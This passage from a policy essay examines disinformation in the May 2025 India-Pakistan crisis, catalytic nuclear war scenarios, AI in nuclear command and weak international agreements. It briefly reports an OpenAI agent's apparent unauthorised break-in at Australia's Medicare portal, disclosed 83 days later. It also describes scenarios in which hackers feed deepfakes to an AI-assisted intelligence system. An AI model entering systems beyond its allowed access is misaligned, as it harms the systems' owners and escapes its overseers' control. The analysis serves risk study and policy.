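The Pakistani military's denial that it had sent drones may have been one of the most consequential falsehoods, and it required no AI. Because of the denial, people in Pakistan saw India's attack on the radars as new aggression rather than retaliation. Clary reports that some members of the elite complained in private that their government should have hit back the night before.

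Pakistan made its claim about the six missiles less than an hour before India struck Nur Khan, an air base near Islamabad. Pakistan may have wanted a pretext to fire its own ballistic missiles, or may have misread signs of the coming Indian attack.

### Fabricated videos and the people who repeated them

In the deepfake of 8 May, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video* traced the footage to a press conference in December 2024. A detection program rated the audio as 99 percent AI-generated and the images as 3 percent, so the forger had probably put a synthetic voice over real footage. Four Indian news outlets reported the admission as genuine, then removed or rewrote their stories.

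The most popular copy that ISD found on X had about 825,000 views and never received a Community Note, a label that X's users add to correct misleading posts. A fake in which President Trump threatened to "erase Pakistan" got one within a day. Many more people know how Trump talks, which probably made that fake easier to spot. In a regional crisis, the most important statements may come from officers whose voices few fact-checkers know.

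The story about Karachi combined propaganda with an apparent hack. On 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account claimed that the whole port was in ashes, in a post that got two million views. Another account supported the claim with footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia. At least ten Indian news channels reported the attack. The next day, a post on the port's official X account said that an Indian strike had caused heavy damage. The port blamed hackers for the post. If that is true, the hackers didn't need a convincing forgery, because they controlled the source people would normally use to check the story.

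Much of the false material was cruder. An official Pakistani government account posted a montage that included a clip from the video game Arma III, and the post received 2.4 million views. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) examined 437 posts on X. Verified accounts had published 179 of them, and only 73 carried a Community Note.

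People also exaggerated the hacking. India's Press Information Bureau rejected the claim about the power grid. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hacktivist Attacks on India Overstated Amid APT36 Espionage Threat* describes more than 100 supposed breaches of Indian organisations. The security firm CloudSEK found that many of them were inflated or invented. In RUSI's *Operation Sindoor and India-Pakistan's Escalated Rivalry in Cyberspace*, the Indian analyst Sameer Patil cites a state agency that counted more than 1.5 million cyber attacks on India, 150 of which succeeded. Patil concludes that the cyber hostilities "did not contribute to the military escalation."

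### Whether the false claims changed decisions

There is no public evidence that a fabricated video or post led to a military decision during the four days. Clary's chronology contains no such case. McClafferty, who interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from both countries, found that the escalation was mostly deliberate and describes disinformation only as something that could accelerate it. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate says that online falsehoods contributed to real escalation, but its findings cover posts and broadcasts, not how governments responded to them.

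Many of the fakes were about things that the governments could easily check. Pakistan's commanders knew whether they had lost two jets, and they could phone the port of Karachi. The most alarming rumour was that India had bombed a nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills. The evidence consisted of unclear videos, at least one of which came from another conflict, and false posts about radiation leaks. Pakistan's leaders would have known whether the store had been hit, but Indian or American officials would have found it harder to rule out a strike and might have wondered whether Pakistan was about to respond.

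Real attacks had clearer effects. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the strike on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate," according to a Reuters interview in BusinessWorld.

Dar also repeated a fake, and may have believed it. Alt News' *Pak deputy PM leads nation in praising air force* reports that he told the Senate about a Daily Telegraph front page that called Pakistan's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". The newspaper never published that page, and Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* says it may be AI-generated. But Dar spoke on 15 May, five days after the ceasefire.

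The lack of evidence is not conclusive, since both governments keep their deliberations secret and an official who acted on a fake would have reason to hide it. One possible exception is the morning of 10 May, when, according to an Indian journalist close to the government, Pakistan's military raised fears of an imminent attack on Karachi's port. Two days of false reports about the port might have contributed to those fears. But the Indian navy was manoeuvring in the western Indian Ocean, so Pakistan had reason to worry even without the false reports.

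Ordinary people may have suffered more from the false claims than governments did. Digital Rights Foundation's *Disinformation Platform Power and the India Pakistan Crisis of 2025* (2026) says disinformation added to the hardships of communities in both countries.

### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is one that a third party starts between two other states, usually hoping to stay out of it. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and remains unchanged. During the Cold War, some people feared that a small nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but none ever did.

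Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital deception is making catalytic nuclear war more plausible, because a group could cause a nuclear war without having a nuclear weapon. Johnson's summary for the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, gives three fictional scenarios. In the first, hackers attack two rival states at once and make each blame the other. In the second, someone floods the internet with fake satellite pictures of a state's missile trucks on the move, and its rival strikes first. In the third, hackers feed a state's AI-assisted intelligence system a deepfake of a rival's generals planning an attack.

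Any of these can work only if the deceiver has access to information that leaders use and the leaders believe the false information. The leaders must also feel that they have to act before they can check it, and their other sources and contacts must fail to expose it.

The fakes of May 2025 reached the public and the press, appearing on television within hours or days. Access to military warning systems is still hypothetical. Johnson argues that even submarines are vulnerable, because someone could plant malicious software while they are being built or are in dock, but gives no example of this happening. AI agents have already broken into civilian infrastructure, which makes an intrusion into military systems easier to imagine but doesn't show that it would succeed.

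**Belief** in a false report has also led a senior official to make a veiled nuclear threat. In 2016, a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was false, and there is no sign that Pakistan prepared any weapons. The article needed no AI to be believed. Research that Johnson cites suggests this is because people accept fakes mainly when the fakes fit what they already believe. Knowing what each side fears may therefore help a deceiver more than better forgeries would.

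**Time pressure** was weaker in May 2025 than in the scenarios. India waited 15 days after the Pahalgam attack before striking, and the two sides usually had several hours between rounds. Either side would have less time if it thought a nuclear missile was already in the air. The **failure of other channels** is the least supported step. Johnson accepts that a state could reassure its rival through diplomats before a false story did serious damage.

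For illustration, suppose each of these four steps has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. A deception would then start a war once in 10,000 attempts. If AI made access certain, the chance would rise to one in 1,000. If a crisis also raised each of the other three chances to 30 percent, it would rise to about one in 37. The same fake could therefore be 27 times as likely to start a war in a crisis as in peacetime. AI also lets a deceiver make many attempts, although officials who have already seen 50 fakes will probably doubt the next one.

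The shooting at Pahalgam was the closest thing to a catalyst in 2025, and it did not rely on deception. If Pakistan sponsored the gunmen, as India says, the shooting does not count as a catalyst, because Pakistan was not a third party. Patil warns that a deepfake or a cyber attack could help trigger a future crisis.

China may also have spread fakes during the 2025 crisis for commercial reasons. ThePrint quotes a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, which cited French intelligence that China had used fake accounts to spread AI and video game images of aircraft debris. The supposed aim was to hurt sales of the French Rafale jets that India flies and help China sell its own. But the commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) acknowledges errors in a chart about China's involvement, so the details are uncertain.

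### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

Hackers could bring two nuclear states closer to war without deceiving anyone. As Johnson notes, armed forces increasingly use the same satellites, radars and data networks for nuclear and conventional operations. Suppose state A breaks into state B's military radio network to track B's tanks, and B uses the same network to send orders to its nuclear missile trucks. If B discovers the intruder, it cannot tell whether A wants to read messages about tanks or block a launch order. B may then scatter its missile trucks in case A attacks. To A, which thinks it has only been tracking tanks, B would appear to be preparing for nuclear war.

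McClafferty lists reconnaissance in computer networks among the actions that a rival may misread as preparation for an attack. This is a form of inadvertent escalation, in which a state deliberately does something without realising that its rival will see it as crossing a line. Threats of punishment do not prevent this, because nobody has decided to escalate, but clearer communication about what each side considers off limits might help prevent it.

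This danger is still hypothetical for hacking, but missiles created a similar ambiguity on 10 May, when India struck Nur Khan, just over a mile from the headquarters that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India was not trying to hit nuclear facilities, though one said the choice of target was partly meant to show that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Pakistan could have taken the strike as a threat to destroy its nuclear command. Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan did fear such an attack, but Clary thinks there isn't enough evidence available to determine how Pakistan understood the strike.

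AI agents could make ambiguous intrusions into military networks more common. Some of these intrusions might have no hostile purpose, like the OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal.

### Classified sources, hotlines and caution

Governments have better information than television viewers. On 8 May, the American vice president, J.D. Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving what CNN described as alarming intelligence, he phoned the Indian prime minister to warn of a dramatic escalation. McClafferty cites a later Wall Street Journal report that American intelligence suggested India had fired a BrahMos cruise missile at Pakistan, which made officials fear nuclear escalation. Such intelligence seems to have mattered more to the American government than anything on social media. But Asif's tweet shows that a minister with access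 to secret intelligence may still speak before consulting it.

India and Pakistan also have a hotline between their military operations chiefs. According to India's timeline, Pakistan's chief called at 9:15 on the morning of 10 May, but his Indian counterpart did not take the call. India said he was in a meeting, though Clary thinks the government was probably deciding what he should say. The two chiefs spoke at 1:15 and agreed on the ceasefire at 3:30. A four-hour wait is tolerable when arranging a ceasefire but far too long when checking whether a missile launch is real. A hotline also cannot settle disagreements about who is in the right. India says it used the hotline on 7 May to explain that it was hitting only terrorist sites, but Pakistan retaliated anyway.

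Fear of nuclear war made both sides careful. India, for example, did not mass ground forces for an invasion. But McClafferty argues that each side's confidence that the other would hold back also encouraged it to take bigger risks with conventional weapons. Each government now believes that it kept the escalation under control, and one interviewee expects the next confrontation to start at the level of escalation where this one stopped. If it does, missiles would already be in the air when the first convincing fake appeared, and leaders would have less time to check it.

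False beliefs may even have helped to end the fighting. Pakistan claimed to have done major damage to Indian air bases, but satellite pictures show almost none. Clary notes that Pakistan seems to have agreed to pursue a ceasefire before it could have assessed its strikes, and suggests that feeling it had hit back made it easier to stop. If someone had proved that morning that the missiles had missed, Pakistan's leaders might have felt they had to fire more.

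## What governments have promised and what can be checked

Some governments are starting to make arrangements for AI similar to the hotline that India and Pakistan used in May 2025. Governments have also promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons and not to damage each other's critical infrastructure. Most of these promises are not legally binding, and outsiders can rarely check whether governments keep them.

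### The American and Chinese statement of 2024

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House (*Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

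The statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. It also covers only the final decision. A government could let AI interpret the radar data, rank the options and draft the order, and still keep the promise as long as a person decided whether to launch. Scharre and Depp call the statement a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

France and Britain have gone further, promising human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover the officers who assess a warning of attack as well as the president or prime minister. Perry World House notes that governments find it easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing it.

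### The General Assembly votes of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. It demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that start decisions about using nuclear weapons on their own. The resolution is not legally binding.

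The Assembly voted on two other resolutions about military AI the same day. The figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against | Nuclear-armed states abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea | China, India, Pakistan |
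| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | None |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | China |

No nuclear-armed state voted for the first resolution. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for command systems, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan thought the resolution left out other nuclear risks from AI and overlooked differences in how states run their systems and how much they disclose.

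The objection about benefits has some basis, since the only benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament. The resolution also covers the whole command system, which makes it much broader than the Lima statement. A vote against it is therefore poor evidence that a government wants AI to launch missiles, and better evidence that it does not want other countries to set rules for its command system.

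The United States objected more broadly to the general resolution on military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes its delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. Talks on autonomous weapons have also moved slowly. In November 2026, governments agreed to work towards rules by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the result, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

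### Two nuclear treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is legally binding. Its five nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament negotiations, and the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Members normally review the treaty every five years. Their May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The conference works by consensus, so one country can block a document over any subject, and the failure is weak evidence of countries' attitudes to AI. But the General Assembly had asked meetings of this kind to develop a common understanding of human control, and this one produced none.

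The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the weapons altogether but binds only the countries that join it. On 4 December 2026, its 75 members, meeting at a UN conference, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons and warned about AI in command and early warning systems. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

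### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments each published an account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments use almost the same words to promise a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The United States and China do not agree on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The Chinese government's text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both call it AI. The difference matters little in itself, but it is a reason to be careful with one government's summary of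 what both have accepted.

Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that before the summit, officials had discussed giving early warnings of potential threats. The published sentences about the channel do not require these warnings.

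The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The boldest claim about that meeting came the next day, in a television interview with the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target might violate the first version but not the second.

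Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this agreement would work. On the day the two leaders met, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

### Norms for cyber operations

The UN's main rules on hacking are older than today's AI agents. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by them. Under these norms, a state should not break international law by intentionally damaging another state's critical infrastructure, or knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts.

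The norms are voluntary, and a government accused of breaking one can deny responsibility, as Russia did after NotPetya. They also leave out much of what AI agents have done so far. They do not ban espionage, and it is debatable whether they cover an intruder who enters a power grid's controls and waits. The norm about territory would probably not have covered OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal, since there is no sign that the American government knew about it.

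A UN working group open to all countries discussed these norms from 2021 to 2025. At the end, its members agreed to set up a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, to continue the work from 2026. Russia wants a binding treaty and most Western governments do not. Because the new body also decides by consensus, each side can block the other.

The group's most practical product may be a directory, opened in 2024, of contacts in each participating government for use during a cyber incident. The UN can test it by sending messages and seeing who replies. This can identify addresses that nobody monitors, but it can't show whether a government would tell the truth in a real incident.

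The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have promised each other less about hacking than about nuclear weapons. In Lima, Biden raised "deep concerns" about Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure, but the American account of the meeting contains no joint commitment to stop them. Two years later, Bessent said that the best defence against Chinese AI models used in cyber attacks was for American companies to keep their lead.

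### Why governments agree on less about propaganda

In 1936, members of the League of Nations drew up a convention against radio broadcasts that stirred up disorder abroad or spread false statements likely to harm international understanding. It bound the states that joined, but the United States never joined, and Britain and France withdrew in the 1980s.

The main difficulty is defining what to ban. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, protects the right to receive and share information "regardless of frontiers". In 2011, Russia and China proposed a code of conduct at the UN under which states would curb information that undermines other countries' political stability. Under such a rule, a government could treat accurate foreign reporting on its own corruption as an attack.

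Canada and Australia avoid this problem by objecting to secrecy and deception instead of content. A treaty on that basis would still require proof of who ran each account. It would also restrict democracies. In 2024, Reuters reported that the American military had used fake accounts to discredit a Chinese Covid vaccine in the Philippines.

Existing international law does not clearly prohibit deceiving another country's voters. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention in another state's affairs. Changing vote totals would probably count as coercion. A fake video of a Senate candidate is meant to persuade voters but doesn't force them to do anything. Some lawyers argue that deception on a large enough scale also takes away voters' free choice, but states have not agreed on how much deception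 that would take.

Xi's proposal in September that the two countries guard against the "misuse or malicious use" of AI has the same weakness, because each government could agree to it while thinking only of the other's propaganda.

### What human control would require

RSIS points out that nobody has settled what "human control" or "oversight" means in a nuclear command system. At a minimum, either term would have to mean that the system cannot send a launch order without a person. That person would also need enough time to think, some evidence that had not passed through the AI, and permission to say no.

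Suppose a warning system gives three serious false alarms in 30 years, and any alarm that people fail to recognise as false leads to a launch. If officers can see independent sensors and recognise 99 percent of false alarms, the chance of a mistaken launch over the 30 years is 3 percent (1 − 0.99³). If they see only an AI summary and recognise half, the chance is 88 percent (1 − 0.5³). A person makes the decision in both cases, so both arrangements are compatible with the Lima statement.

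AI can also influence a decision long before a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) argues that greater speed may weaken oversight of both war plans and the decision to use them. A president might have ten minutes to choose among three options, with no way of knowing which others a planning program had discarded months earlier.

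### Why inspectors cannot count software

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year, and satellites helped them check the numbers between inspections. Missiles are large and take years to build, so it is hard to hide hundreds of them.

Software has none of these properties. The difference between a program that waits for an officer's approval and one that doesn't may be a single line of code. A state could show inspectors the first program and install the second after they left. The inspectors also couldn't prove that no other copy existed.

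Cryptography can solve part of the problem. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly produces a different code. Inspectors could record the code on one visit and compare it on the next, without reading the file. A match would show that the file had not changed, but not what the program did or whether the command system was running it.

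Inspections can also endanger the state that allows them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to reveal cheating can also reveal how to attack. For example, if a state proved that two officers in a particular bunker had to approve every launch, its enemies would know which bunker to destroy.

### What outsiders could check

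Governments could instead check some of the human arrangements around the software.

| Measure | What outsiders could see | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Whether it exists and how precise it is | Whether crews follow it |
| Launch procedures | How many people have to act, if the state demonstrates this | A second procedure for wartime |
| Exercises | Whether officers question the AI's advice | Whether they would do so in a war |
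| Fail-safe reviews | Whether a review took place and who led it | Most of the findings |
| Incident notification | Whether the state reported incidents that others detected | Incidents that nobody else noticed |

A fail-safe review is a thorough, independent and regular examination of how a state's nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of its weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that take account of AI. It argues that earlier reviews could assume systems mostly behaved as designed and engineers could test them adequately, but that neither assumption is safe with AI. Too few people can do this work, because most developers of advanced models do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

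A promise to notify another country of an event is easiest to check when that country can detect the event itself. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Satellites can detect a launch, so a state that failed to give notice would probably be caught. A promise to report AI errors would be harder to check, because other countries might never learn that an AI system inside a command post had misread a radar signal.

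An incident channel could be more useful for accidental break-ins, because the victim may eventually discover them. If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese military network by mistake, a quick message from the American government could keep China from treating the break-in as preparation for an attack, provided the government knew about it in time. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, so a channel between governments would also need rules on how quickly companies report break-ins to their own government.

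### Modest agreements and false comfort

Perry World House argues for making agreements now. It expects them to stay relevant for years because militaries adopt AI slowly. Companies could also help, because governments could refer to some of the standards and testing methods they have already published without revealing secret programs. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements have to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

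The opposing argument is that a promise nobody can check may reassure people without making them safer. Suppose state A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that state B keeps humans in control, and B then promises to do so. If every state that keeps humans in control would make this promise, but so would 90 percent of those that don't, A's estimate should rise only to 82 percent. If B also demonstrates its procedures, and only 30 percent of states without human control could pass that test, the estimate should rise to 94 percent. A government would be wrong to treat the promise alone as proof, especially if it then stopped asking about warning systems and war plans.

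A promise needs more checking when a government could gain more by breaking it. Few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them, so most have their own reasons to keep a promise that humans will control nuclear weapons. That promise is least reliable when a government doubts that it could retaliate after a first strike. Governments have much less reason to stay out of a rival's power grid, where secret access could be valuable in a war, so an unverified promise to stay out deserves less trust.

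A fail-safe review can make a mistaken launch less likely even if rival states never believe it took place, because the state that carries it out can find and fix faults in its own warning system.
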